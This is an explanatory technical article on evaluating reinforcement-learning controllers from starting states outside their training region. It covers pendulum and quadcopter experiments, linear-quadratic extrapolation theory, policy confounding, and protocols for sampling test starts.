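# Testing reinforcement-learning policies on starting states outside their training range

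## What does it mean to start a policy outside its training region?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts itself to increase its total reward. In many standard tasks, nearly all training attempts begin in almost the same place, and researchers commonly score the finished controller from there too. A high score is then not enough to tell whether the controller can do the task from other starting points, and the direct way to find out is to start it from some of them.

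### A pole on a cart

A simple case is a cart with a pole hinged to its top. The controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling over. The details here come from *Inverted Pendulum*, a version of this task in Gymnasium, a widely used open-source library of training environments.

The state is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, here the position of the cart, the angle of the pole, and the velocity of each. An action is a push on the cart of up to 3 newtons either way. The policy, or controller, is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action from the current state. The policy receives a reward of 1 for each time step in which the pole is less than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) from vertical. The episode ends when the pole leans further than that, or after 1,000 steps. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, so it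 is at most 1,000 here. A rollout is one run of a policy from a starting state to the end of the episode.

At the start of each episode the environment draws all four numbers at random between −0.01 and 0.01. The pole therefore begins within about 0.6 of a degree of vertical, a twentieth of the lean that ends the episode. This rule for drawing starts is the starting-state distribution, p(s₀), where s₀ is the state at step zero. Training searches for the policy with the highest average return over that distribution. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the goal as

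π⋆ = argmax over π of E[R(s₀)], with s₀ drawn from p(s₀),

where R(s₀) is the return that policy π can expect from s₀. A start that p never produces has no weight of its own in this average. If the policy would drop the pole from a standing start at 0.05 radians, the training score need not show it.

### The training region and the visited states

*Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) defines the set of initial states as all states with a probability above zero under the starting-state distribution. That set is the training region. For the pole on the cart, it is a four-dimensional box 0.02 wide along each dimension. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) instead models the starting states with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which gives every state some tiny chance of coming up.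 A tester then has to choose a cut-off, such as three standard deviations, to define "outside".

During training, the policy passes through many states far outside the box of training starts. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) defines these visited states as all the states reached, at any step, when every version of the controller produced in training is run from every training start. The early versions add many of these states because an untrained network usually puts out forces near zero, so the pole falls and the first episodes pass through every lean up to the limit of 0.2 radians. If a tester starts the pole at 0.1 radians, tipping outward at about the speed of a pole that has fallen that far, the start is ten times further out than any training start, but the policy has passed through similar states many times in training.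 A start with the same lean may be entirely new if the pole is swinging fast back towards vertical and the cart is racing the other way.

Razin and colleagues saw the first kind of case in simulation. They trained neural networks to bring a pendulum and, in a second task, a small quadcopter to a target position. Both systems fell during the first rounds of training, and the finished controllers then did nearly perfectly from new starts lower than any they had trained from. But a policy that visited a state during training may still perform poorly from it. Lan and colleagues point out that the mix of visited states often shifts as training goes on. A state that only the early, less capable versions of the policy reached may therefore have little effect on the final one.

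Physics can also bring a robot from an unfamiliar starting state to familiar ones. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) found in *Learning to Locomote* that the range of starting states had little effect on learning for two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. Their explanation is that both bodies are stable once they have dropped to the ground, so very different starts soon settle into similar states.

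A start inside the region can also lead out of it. A walking robot that begins upright is in mid-stride a moment later, in a posture from which no training episode began. The states it reaches next depend on the policy. Lan and colleagues took six trained controllers for Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, all with the same starting-state distribution, and plotted the states they passed through on a two-dimensional map. The six sets hardly overlapped, even for controllers trained with the same algorithm. Each controller held its upper body in a different fixed posture and balanced in a different way. Such maps distort distances, so the plot doesn't show how far apart the sets are, but it does suggest that we can infer little from a shared training region about which states a given policy has practised.

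### Interpolation, extrapolation and states that no policy can reach

Interpolation is a policy's performance from new starting states inside the training region, and extrapolation is its performance from starting states outside it. For example, starting a pole at 0.007 radians tests interpolation, and starting it at 0.07 radians tests extrapolation.

Kirk and colleagues add an intermediate case for training regions that have dents or holes. Suppose training starts the pole either leaning by up to 0.1 radians and at rest, or upright and turning at up to 0.1 radians per second. A start that leans by 0.04 radians and turns at 0.04 radians per second combines two values that training has covered separately but never together. It lies outside the region but inside its convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains the region. Kirk and colleagues call success on such starts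 combinatorial interpolation and reserve "extrapolation" for starts outside the hull. Under the plain definition above, both cases are extrapolation, though the first is probably easier.

An older scheme uses the same two words with different meanings. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) sorted states by how a policy could reach them. Let π be the trained policy, S₀ the set of training starts, S the set of all valid states, and α a small positive number.

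| Class | Which states belong to it | Name for good performance there |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy, S_on | Those that π meets with probability above α when it starts from S₀ | Repetition |
| Off-policy, S_off | Those that some policy meets with probability above α, but π does not | Interpolation |
| Unreachable, S_unreachable | The rest of S: valid states that no policy meets with probability above α | Extrapolation |

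Good performance has a formal meaning too. For a state s, let v̂(s) be the return that the trained agent predicts for itself, v_π(s) the return it really gets on average, and v⋆(s) the best average return that any policy could get. Repetition requires, for every s in S_on,

|v̂(s) − v_π(s)| < δ and v⋆(s) − v_π(s) < β,

with δ and β small. In words, the prediction is close to the truth, and the truth is close to the best possible. For the other two classes Witty and colleagues replace v(s) by q(s, a), the return from taking action a first and following the policy afterwards:

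|q̂(s, a) − q_π(s, a)| < δ and q⋆(s, a) − q_π(s, a) < β, for every action a.

Because this has to hold for every action, the policy must do well even after a bad first move. The conditions are hard to check. The first assumes that the agent produces explicit value estimates, as Witty and colleagues note in the shorter workshop version of the paper, but many policies don't. The second requires q⋆, which testers seldom know.

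A small grid can illustrate an unreachable state. The agent starts on a fixed square at the left, and every move takes it one column to the right, either straight or diagonally. No sequence of moves leads to the top left corner, but an agent placed there could still reach the goal. In their main experiment, on a video game similar to Pac-Man, Witty and colleagues created an unreachable state by marking one stretch of track as already covered, and the agent's reward fell by a factor of ten.

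Witty and colleagues justify this standard with the example of an agent that keeps a separate entry for each state in a table. With enough exploration, the agent could visit every reachable state during training and pass the repetition and interpolation tests perfectly without applying anything it learned in one state to another. Few people would say that such an agent generalises. A second, practical reason is that a tester without the training records cannot tell which off-policy states the agent has already visited.

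The argument is convincing for small grids but weaker for physical systems. No table can hold every angle and velocity of a pole, so performing well from states that training could have reached is already evidence of some generalisation. Reachability also becomes a very loose criterion. A pole that starts at 0.15 radians is far outside the training region, but a policy that pushes the wrong way reaches that angle within an episode, so the 2018 scheme counts it as an off-policy state and a test of interpolation. Little is unreachable except oddities, such as a pole far past the 0.2-radian limit, where the episode would already have ended. In a continuous space the chance of hitting any exact state is normally zero, so for the threshold α, "meets s" has to mean "comes close to s". For control problems, the training region is the more useful boundary, because a tester can read it off the environment's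 settings.

### A new start is different from a new world

When a policy fails in a new situation, the starting state is only one of the things that may have changed. Zhao and colleagues separate the possible changes by splitting the environment into parts. One function, f, turns the state into what the controller observes. Another, g, turns the chosen action into a physical effect, and a third, h, turns the current state and that effect into the next state. A heavier pole or more friction changes h, a moved camera changes f, and a worn motor changes g. None of these functions changes with a new starting state or a new goal, though a new goal does change the reward.

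Changing the starting state and changing the physics lead to different interpretations of a failure. A policy that drops a pole starting at 0.1 radians has failed under the same physics it trained on, while a policy that drops a pole of twice the weight may still work perfectly under the original physics. Witty and colleagues accordingly treat changes to the transition rule as a separate subject, transfer learning.

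Test environments often mix the two. Of the 55 that Kirk and colleagues reviewed, 42 vary the state, but 34 vary more than one thing and only nine vary the state alone. Charniak (2020), in *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes*, shows how this mixing can make test scores hard to interpret. Charniak trained agents to reach a goal on a seven-by-seven grid, walls included, and then tested them with the goal on squares where it had never been during training. The position of the goal is part of the state, so these starts are unreachable in the sense of Witty and colleagues. One type of agent, after training on 16 layouts, finished about 5% of the test layouts. But an agent that had trained with a single goal kept heading for the old one. Its starting square may have been familiar, so we can learn very little from the score about how it copes with an unfamiliar position.

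Experimenters have to separate these changes deliberately. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are large models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. They shifted the object that the robot had to pick up, moving it 4 to 12 cm, and left the instruction and the rest of the scene unchanged. Moving the object also changes the camera image, which is unavoidable for a policy that works from images, but the camera itself, the function f, stays the same.

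### Why the starting state deserves its own test

Testing a policy from an unusual starting state also tests how well it recovers from a disturbance. Reinforcement learning usually assumes the Markov property, which means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If someone shoves the cart halfway through an episode and the pole ends up at 0.1 radians, what follows is the same as in an episode that began in that state, apart from the number of steps left. The equivalence is looser for policies with memory, because a policy that has just started has no record of what came before.

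Common benchmarks reveal little about how policies handle starts outside their training range, because their starting states vary so little. Gymnasium's *MuJoCo* collection has eleven simulated bodies, and each begins from one fixed state with some noise added. Reda and colleagues describe the starts in many walking benchmarks as "nearly deterministic". Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, which is similar to the inverted pendulum, draws its starting values within 0.05 of zero. Gymnasium's swing-up pendulum is one exception. It can start at any angle in the full circle, so a test can go outside the training range only by using higher starting speeds.

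In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) already called the standard training and testing scenarios very limited and said that they produce "trajectory-centric policies", which work along a single habitual path. Nearly a decade later, the same narrowness appears in tests of robot manipulation. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks, gives each task 50 standard starts. Ide and colleagues measured these starts for the ten tasks in which the robot picks up a named object. The object's position is the same across the starts in six of the tasks and varies by at most 1.9 cm in the other four. The demonstrations from which models learn these tasks begin within 5 mm of the same positions.

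Starting states in real use are not so regular. Lan and colleagues give the example of a self-driving system that takes over from a human in the middle of a drive. Its designers can assume very little about the car's speed or position, and the system has to cope with any state from which safe driving is still possible. This reasoning led them to relay evaluation, in which a policy takes over partway through another trained agent's successful run. In manipulation, *RoboRecover* (2026) compared predefined starts with starts partway through a task, after the robot had strayed from its course. All six policies in its LIBERO tests succeeded at least 85% of the time from the predefined starts. From the partway starts, the highest success rate was 64%.

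## Why can policies that do equally well in training differ on new starting states?

Two policies can have identical training scores and still behave quite differently from a new starting state, because the score does not depend on what they do in states they never reach during training. How often this happens depends on the learning algorithm and on the states the policy visited before it became good at the task.

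### Two policies with identical training records

Ide and colleagues give a very small example in an appendix. The state is a single number x, and the action a changes it at each step by the rule

x′ = 1.1x + a.

If the policy does nothing, x grows by 10% per step. An episode fails as soon as |x| reaches 1 and succeeds if |x| stays below 1 for a fixed number of steps, which is at least eight. Training episodes start with x between −0.5 and 0.5.

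The full-range policy always chooses a = −0.6x. The half-range policy does the same when |x| is below 0.5 and does nothing (a = 0) otherwise.

From any training start, both policies give x′ = 1.1x − 0.6x = 0.5x. A start at 0.4 leads to 0.2, then 0.1, then 0.05. The state never leaves the training region, so the half-range policy never uses the part of its rule that differs. Both policies produce the same actions, states and scores, so no amount of testing from these starts can distinguish them.

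Suppose a tester now draws starts evenly from −0.95 to 0.95. The full-range policy still halves x at every step and succeeds every time, so all of these starts are solvable. The half-range policy lets x grow from any start beyond 0.5 in either direction. For example, 0.6 becomes 0.66, 0.73, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.97, and the episode fails at the sixth step with 1.06. Failure takes longest from the starts nearest 0.5, at eight steps, so the episode has to last at least that long. The half-range policy therefore succeeds only from starts between −0.5 and 0.5, and its success rate is 1/1.9, or about 53%.

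If a policy instead stops acting at a point c between 0.5 and 0.95, its success rate on the wider range is c/0.95. A policy with a perfect training score can therefore have any success rate from 53% to 100% there.

The half-range policy is contrived, and the example shows only that such a pair can exist, not that training would ever produce one. However, the same paper reports two robot models that both succeed from about 98% of the standard starts, while one succeeds from 22% of a set of new starts and the other from 89%. The example also needs a policy that can follow different rules for different values of x. If the action had to be a fixed multiple of x, the action at one training state would determine the action everywhere. When the state contains two or more numbers, even that restriction doesn't guarantee that the actions at the training states determine the actions elsewhere.

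### A linear system with infinitely many optimal controllers

Razin and colleagues worked this out for the linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control engineering. The state x is a list of D numbers, and it changes by the rule

x_{h+1} = Ax_h + Bu_h,

where u_h is the action at step h. The matrix A describes how the system moves by itself, and B describes what the actions do to it. The controller is a matrix K that computes the action as u = Kx. The target is the zero state. The cost adds up the squared distance from the target over H steps (the horizon), and usually the squared size of the actions as well.

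Razin and colleagues make the actions free and let the controller push the state in every direction. For a set S of training starts, the cost is then

J(K; S) = average over x₀ in S of Σ ‖(A + BK)^h x₀‖², summed from h = 0 to H.

Here ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, and A + BK is the matrix that moves the state by one step while the controller is acting. The term for h = 0 is the start itself, which no controller can change. All the later terms are zero if the controller brings the state to zero in a single step. A controller is therefore optimal in training exactly when

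(A + BK)x₀ = 0 for every training start x₀.

This condition determines what K does to every vector in the span of the training starts, meaning the starts and all their weighted sums. It leaves K free in every other direction. For example, if the state has two numbers and the only training start is (1, 0), the condition determines the first column of K, but the two entries of the second column can have any value. Infinitely many controllers therefore have a perfect training score but behave differently when started from (0, 1).

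The boundary here depends on the direction of the starting state, not on how far it is from the training region. The start (10, 0) is ten times further out than the training start, but every optimal controller handles it, because a linear controller's response scales in proportion to the state. The theory therefore explains little about real systems in which a larger disturbance is harder to correct.

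The assumption that actions are free also matters. In one example with costly actions and an unlimited horizon, Razin and colleagues prove that only one controller is optimal. That controller removes about 62% of the state at each step, and the system moves the remainder to the next coordinate. The state therefore passes through every direction even under optimal control, so the training cost depends on what the controller does in all of them. In a second example, the system does not move the state between coordinates, and infinitely many controllers are optimal even though actions are costly.

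### Measuring extrapolation in the linear case

To compare optimal controllers, Razin and colleagues test them from a set U of starts of length 1. These starts are perpendicular to each other and to all the training starts, and together they cover every untrained direction. There are two measures:

- The optimality measure is E_opt(K) = average over x₀ in U of ‖(A + BK)x₀‖². This is the squared distance from the target after one step.
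- The cost measure is E_cost(K) = J(K; U) − J⋆(U), where J⋆(U) is the lowest cost that any controller can have from these starts. It takes the whole run into account.

Both measures are zero only if the controller brings every start in U to the target in one step. Their size depends on the system, so Razin and colleagues divide each by its value for a baseline controller, which is optimal from the training starts and does nothing in the untrained directions. A ratio of 1 means no extrapolation, and 0 means perfect extrapolation. The ratio could in principle exceed 1 if a controller's actions in the untrained directions were worse than doing nothing.

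### How early failures teach a controller about new directions

The learning algorithm chooses among the optimal controllers. Razin and colleagues analyse policy gradient, a family of methods that repeatedly adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that improves the score. K starts as a matrix of zeros, and each update is

K ← K − η∇J(K; S),

where ∇J is the slope of the cost and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In this analysis the slope comes exactly from the equations of the system, whereas most reinforcement learning estimates it from sampled episodes.

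Each update tends to improve the controller's response to the states it has just visited. A finished controller visits very few states because it drives the system straight from the start to zero. Early controllers are worse and let the system wander, so they may visit states in new directions.

By Proposition 1 of the paper, K can learn to respond to directions outside the span of the training starts only if training visits states outside that span. If a state x is perpendicular to every state visited in training, then Kx = 0 after any number of updates, because K starts at zero and every row of ∇J is a weighted sum of visited states. If the visited states never leave the span of the training starts, the optimality ratio is exactly 1.

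We can check this by hand in two dimensions. Let A and B both be the identity matrix, so the state stays put unless the controller moves it, and train from (1, 0). The first controller does nothing, so the state remains at (1, 0). Later controllers shrink the first coordinate, but the second is always zero, so training never changes how the controller responds to it. The finished controller brings (1, 0) to the target in one step. It does nothing from (0, 1), however long the episode lasts, and it moves (1, 1) to (0, 1) and leaves it there. Both ratios are 1 at every horizon.

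Now let A swap the two numbers. Without control, the state goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and back again. Let a be the fraction of the first number that the controller cancels as it moves into second place, and b the fraction of the second number that it cancels as it moves into first place. At horizon 2, a run from (1, 0) passes through (0, 1 − a) and ends at ((1 − a)(1 − b), 0). The cost is

J = 1 + (1 − a)² + (1 − a)²(1 − b)².

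Setting a = 1 minimises this cost for any b, so controllers with a = 1 get the same training score even if their values of b differ. But training starts at a = b = 0, where the slope is −4 for a and −2 for b. With a learning rate of 1/4, the first update gives a = 1 and b = 1/2. Training then stops, because the state now reaches zero in one step and b no longer affects the cost. From the new start (0, 1), this controller moves the state to (1/2, 0) and then to zero. The baseline controller moves it to (1, 0) first. After one step, the squared distances from zero are 1/4 for the trained controller and 1 for the baseline, so the trained controller has 25% of the baseline's error.

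A longer episode gives the untrained controller more time to drift. At horizon 18, the slopes are −180 and −162, and a learning rate of 1/180 gives a = 1 and b = 0.9. The remaining error is 0.1², or 1%.

Proposition 2 extends this to D dimensions. The matrix A now moves each number to the next place in a cycle, the only training start has a 1 in first place and zeros elsewhere, H is a multiple of D, and the learning rate is 1/(H²/D + H). Policy gradient then reaches an optimal controller for which both ratios are at most

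4(D − 1)²/(H + D)².

In two dimensions, the ratios equal this bound. In five dimensions at horizon 5, the bound is 64%, but the exact formula in the proof gives an optimality ratio of 30%. The bound approaches zero as the horizon grows.

The result depends on details unrelated to the training score, such as the learning rate and which numbers the cost includes. If we minimize the two-dimensional cost at horizon 2 with extremely small steps instead of one large one, about 57% of the error remains. As a gradually rises, less of the state reaches the second position, so b has less time to improve. If the cost includes only the first number, it becomes 1 + (1 − a)²(1 − b)², and the slopes for a and b are equal. A single step with a learning rate of 1/2 then gives a = b = 1, which is perfect extrapolation even at horizon 2.

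The theory also differs from a well-known result about supervised learning. When many linear models fit the labelled examples equally well, gradient descent finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. In the control problem, the optimal controller with the smallest sum is the baseline that does not extrapolate at all, but policy gradient finds a different one. In the swap example at horizon 2, the squared weights of policy gradient's controller add up to 1.25, compared with 1 for the baseline.

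### What happens in a typical system?

The identity and the cycle are extreme cases, chosen to prevent or encourage exploration. For a more typical system, Razin and colleagues draw the entries of A at random from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√D. From any starting state, such a system almost certainly visits states that together span every direction within D steps, so extrapolation is at least possible.

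Theorem 1 states that some extrapolation does occur. For any horizon above 1, and for a learning rate η of at most 1/(4DH(H − 1)(4H − 1)!!), the controller K₂ after one update satisfies

mean E_opt(K₂) / mean E_opt(baseline) ≤ 1 − ηH(H − 1)/D,

where the means are over random choices of A. The double exclamation mark stands for a product of odd numbers, for example 7!! = 7 × 5 × 3 = 105.

Even at the highest permitted learning rate, the guaranteed improvement is only one part in 1,680 for D = H = 2 and about one part in 65 billion for D = H = 5. A second version of the theorem applies to a single random system with high probability, but only when the state has very many dimensions. For one training start, horizon 2 and 95% probability, it needs at least 25,201. Razin and colleagues list the fast-growing product as one of the theorem's limits. The others are that it covers only the first update,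 only the optimality measure and only matrices with normally distributed entries.

Their experiments suggest that the real effect is much larger. They trained linear controllers with D = H = 5, in 20 runs for each type of system. The controllers did not extrapolate on the identity system, but they extrapolated substantially, though not fully, on the cycle and the random systems. Extending the horizon to 8 improved the results, but training became unstable at much longer horizons. Controllers often extrapolated less on random systems than on the cycle, which the theory does not explain.

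### The pendulum and the quadcopter

Proposition 1 need not hold for neural networks, because an update that changes a network's response to one state usually changes its responses to others, including states it has never visited. Razin and colleagues' pendulum and quadcopter experiments show to what extent the same pattern appears with networks.

Training used two starting states, with the pendulum at rest about 29 degrees to either side of upright. The five test starts were all lower, including one with the pendulum hanging straight down. The trained controller brought the pendulum to within 0.04 radians (about 2 degrees) of upright from all five.

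For comparison, Razin and colleagues trained a second network with an altered objective that also rewarded it for moving the pendulum to the wrong position from the test starts. This network balanced the pendulum from both training starts but left it hanging down from all five test starts. It is a learned counterpart of the half-range policy and shows that a network can fit the training starts without extrapolating, although ordinary policy gradient did not produce such a network.

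The quadcopter results were more mixed. The quadcopter had to hover steadily at height 1, and its seven training starts were at heights between 0.75 and 1.25. The table gives the results from five new starts at height 0.5 for the controller whose cost measure was the median of five training runs.

| Sideways position at the start (x, y) | Final height | Final vertical speed |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.01 |
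| (0.25, 0) | 1.02 | −0.03 |
| (0, 0.25) | 1.04 | −0.06 |
| (−0.25, 0) | 0.50 | −3.19 |
| (0, −0.25) | 0.88 | −0.05 |

Three of the five runs ended close to the target, one ended somewhat low, and one ended with the quadcopter tumbling and falling fast. The four starts away from the centre are equally far from the target and differ only in direction, yet the results range from a near-hover to a fall. Razin and colleagues describe the extrapolation as near-perfect because the cost ratio is close to zero, but that ratio is an average over the test starts and can be close to zero even when one run fails. The comparison network, trained with the altered objective, ended near the ground from all five starts.

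Results worsened with distance. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues added five starts at height 0.25, and in all five the quadcopter was still falling at a speed of at least 1.4 when the episode ended.

The best results therefore came from starts somewhat below the training ones. This fits the theory, since both systems fell through lower states early in training. A further experiment fits the theory less well. Razin and colleagues trained a quadcopter from a hover at the target and from four starts at height 0.5, each 0.5 to one side. They then tested it from the same height at sideways distances from 0 to 1.25. All five runs ended within 0.2 of the target position, although the quadcopter was still moving, sometimes quickly. An uncontrolled quadcopter falls straight down, so falling cannot have taken it to the more distant starts. Half-trained controllers may have pushed it sideways,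 or the network may have carried over what it learned from nearby states. Razin and colleagues conclude that non-linear systems need a better measure of exploration, and suggest that choosing training starts for the exploration they produce could improve extrapolation.

### Habits that form along the usual path

In the swap example, the controller keeps what it learned from its early failures because training stops as soon as the score is perfect. Training a neural network usually continues for much longer. As the policy settles on one way of doing the task, its recent experience narrows, and further updates can erase responses it learned earlier.

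*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes one way this happens, called policy confounding. In one of its examples, Key2Door, the agent has to collect a key near the left end of a corridor and then open a door at the right end. The agent observes only which cell it is in, but it can use a record of its recent observations to work out whether it has collected the key. Every training episode starts in the leftmost cell.

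Early in training, the agent moves more or less at random, so it may be near the door with or without the key. Once it has learned the shortest route, it always has the key by the time it gets there. Its position is then enough to choose the correct action, and the network can ignore the record of past cells. For the test, Suau and colleagues start the agent in the second-to-last cell without the key. It should go left to fetch the key, but an agent that has learned to rely on position alone goes right.

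The formal definition compares what happens along the usual path with what happens when someone intervenes. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state s that the policy uses, such as its position. The policy π confounds Φ if, for some state and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same kind of difference appears in the next state. The left side is the reward for action a in the states that π actually visits. The "do" on the right means that an experimenter sets Φ(s) directly, so that every state sharing those values counts, including those that π never visits. At the last cell before the door, moving right always earns the reward on the usual path. If an experimenter places the agent there, the reward depends on whether it has the key. Starting a policy in an unusual state is an intervention of this kind.

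Suau and colleagues trained agents with two common algorithms and averaged the results over ten runs. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updates the policy using only fresh episodes from the current policy. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that includes steps from many earlier versions of the policy. Both learned the training task well. From the new start in Key2Door, the PPO agents improved at first and then got worse as they settled on one route, while the DQN agents stayed optimal. The same happened in two other small grid worlds, where a change to the maze forced the agent off its usual path.

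The size of the replay buffer helps explain the difference. When Suau and colleagues reduced it from 100,000 steps to the latest 10,000, the DQN agents also performed worse when off the usual path. The smaller buffer soon held only steps taken by recent policies. This is one way that states visited only early in training can lose their effect on the final policy.

Suau and colleagues also checked whether the networks ignored the missing information. They used another of the grid worlds, Frozen T-Maze, in which a coloured signal at the start shows which of two goals is correct. They changed the colour in the agent's record and measured how much its choice of action changed. After 10,000 training steps, changing the colour had a strong effect in the top right cell of the maze. After 100,000 steps, the network had stopped using the signal there, and changing the colour had an effect only in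 the starting cell.

When random actions replaced 20% of the agent's choices, PPO kept its performance off the usual path in Frozen T-Maze but not in Key2Door, perhaps because random moves seldom take an agent all the way along the corridor without the key. These tasks are very simple, and Suau and colleagues leave open how strong the effect is in realistic ones. They suggest that the fixed postures of the Humanoid controllers studied by Lan and colleagues are a simple form of the same problem.

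### How the update rule can weaken a habit

PPO's failure in these tests may have come from a detail of how programmers usually implement it. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, examined the number by which a policy-gradient method multiplies each update. One option is the Q-value, Q(s, a), the expected return after action a. Another is the advantage, which subtracts the average return V over all the states that look the same to the network:

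A_Φ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s)).

Researchers normally use the advantage because it makes the updates less noisy. Suau proves that it can also be written as

A_Φ(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃),

where P is the probability of this particular state and action among all those that look the same, and Q̃ is the average Q-value of the others. A combination that comes up all the time has P close to 1, so its advantage is close to zero. A rare combination keeps almost the full difference.

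Suau calculated the values for a version of Key2Door in which the agent directly observes whether it has the key. The table shows what happens at location 6, next to the door, if the network uses only the agent's position.

| Probability of choosing the best action | Probability of having the key at location 6 | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
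| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The Q-values of these two moves are 1 and 0 in every row. An agent that trains on Q-values therefore receives a full push towards moving right each time it has the key, but no correction when it makes the mistake. An agent that trains on advantages soon receives almost no push from the familiar success, but a strong correction from the rare mistake. The two kinds of update are the same when averaged over unlimited experience, but they differ in practice because each update uses a limited batch, which may contain no examples of the rare case.

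In the experiments, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the training and test versions of all three grid worlds. Agents trained on Q-values did well in training but poorly in the tests. Larger batches helped the Q-value agents in two of the three worlds but made little difference in Frozen T-Maze.

Most PPO implementations also normalise the advantages, rescaling them to a standard range within each batch. When Suau did this, the agents again failed the Key2Door test. Suau suggests that normalisation is why PPO did badly in the earlier study, which used the default settings. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from the same three grid worlds, which Suau and colleagues had designed to produce the problem. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex tasks and notes that using the advantage does not guarantee that a policy will rely on the right information.

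## How are test starting states chosen, and how do testers know they can be solved?

A tester can distinguish policies with equal training scores only by running them from other starting states, and has to choose which ones. Starts just outside the training region may reveal no differences, while even a perfect controller may fail from starts very far outside it. Several of these difficulties arose in an early protocol, although it varied the physics of its tasks more than their starting states.

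### A protocol from 2018

In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) made three versions of each of six simulated control tasks. The deterministic version (D) keeps physical parameters such as mass and length at their default values. The random version (R) draws each parameter from a range around the default at the start of every episode. The extreme version (E) draws each one from just below or just above that range. For the pendulum, the length is 1 in D, 0.75 to 1.25 in R, and either 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5 in E.

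They trained agents on each version, tested them on each, and condensed the success rates into three scores:

- Default is the success rate after training and testing on D.
- Interpolation is the success rate after training and testing on R.
- Extrapolation is the geometric mean of three success rates: trained on D and tested on R, trained on D and tested on E, and trained on R and tested on E.

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product, so a single zero makes the score zero. The table gives some of the results for PPO and advantage actor-critic (A2C), another common algorithm.

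| Algorithm and task | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, average of six tasks | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| A2C, average of six tasks | 78% | 77% | 64% |
| PPO, Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 86% | 40% | 10% |
| PPO, MountainCar (driving up a hill) | 100% | 84% | 90% |
| PPO, Pendulum | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| A2C, Pendulum | 100% | 100% | 90% |

The two algorithms have the same average default score, but A2C's average extrapolation score is 15 points higher. The pendulum task accounts for all of this difference, because PPO failed to learn it even in its default version. Over the other five tasks, both algorithms have an average extrapolation score of 58%. A low extrapolation score can therefore mean that training failed, and only the default score for the same task can rule this out.

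The extrapolation score also describes an algorithm rather than a single controller, because it combines agents from two training versions. The generalisation gap of a single agent trained on R would be its success rate on R minus its success rate on E, but the three scores don't include its success rate on E.

Version E is also limited because every parameter lies outside its R range at the same time. In the task with HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, three parameters vary, and R and E each cover one eighth of the space of possible values. Neither version covers the remaining three quarters, where only one or two parameters lie outside their R ranges.

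Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that agents trained on D would struggle on R and fail on E, so the drop in performance between them partly reflects that choice. On MountainCar, however, several algorithms did better at extrapolation than at interpolation. Packer and colleagues suspected that E contained many easy cases, such as a light car with a strong engine. They plotted reward against the two parameters and found that it was higher in E's regions, so moving further from the training values had made the task easier.

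All these versions draw the starting state by the same rule, so the scores measure how well agents perform under new physics. A tester can apply the same scheme to starting states by varying positions and velocities instead of masses and lengths. D is then a single fixed start, R is the training region, and E is a set of starts outside that region.

### Widening the range of every variable

The simplest way to get starts outside the training region is to widen the range of every state variable and draw evenly from the larger box. If the tester multiplies each of d ranges by a factor c, the share of the new box that lies inside the training region is

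1/c^d.

The pole on the cart has four state variables, and the quadcopter of Razin and colleagues has twelve. If testers double the range of every variable, the training region takes up 1/16 of the test region's volume for the pole and 1/4096 for the quadcopter. Among 1,000 random starts in the test region, about 63 would fall inside the training region for the pole and most likely none for the quadcopter.

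A pooled score over the wider box then measures almost nothing but extrapolation. If a policy succeeds from every start inside the training region and from 40% of those outside, its pooled score is about 44% in four dimensions and 40% in twelve, so its perfect performance inside barely affects the score. Even if each of twelve ranges grows by only a tenth, about two thirds of the starts fall outside the training region.

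When there are many variables, most starts in the wider box are also extreme combinations. If twelve ranges are doubled and starts are drawn uniformly, an average start has six variables outside their training range. In 97% of starts, at least one variable is more than one and a half times as far from the centre as training allowed. Such a test gives little information about how the policy performs when only one variable is slightly outside its range, which may be more likely in use.

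### Shells and grids

Sampling in shells separates near starts from far ones. The tester first has to put all variables on a common scale, for example by defining the distance of a start x as

r(x) = the largest value of |x_i − c_i|/w_i over all variables i,

where c_i is the middle of the training range for variable i and w_i is half its width. The training region is the set with r ≤ 1. The tester can then run the same number of rollouts in the shell from 1 to 1.25, the shell from 1.25 to 1.5, and so on, and plot the success rate against distance.

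The curve shows how quickly performance falls, but each point averages over all directions. Razin and colleagues' quadcopter experiments showed that a policy can nearly hover from one start and fall from another at the same distance. The distance scale is also a convention, so twice the usual angle and twice the usual speed have the same r, even though one may be much harder to correct.

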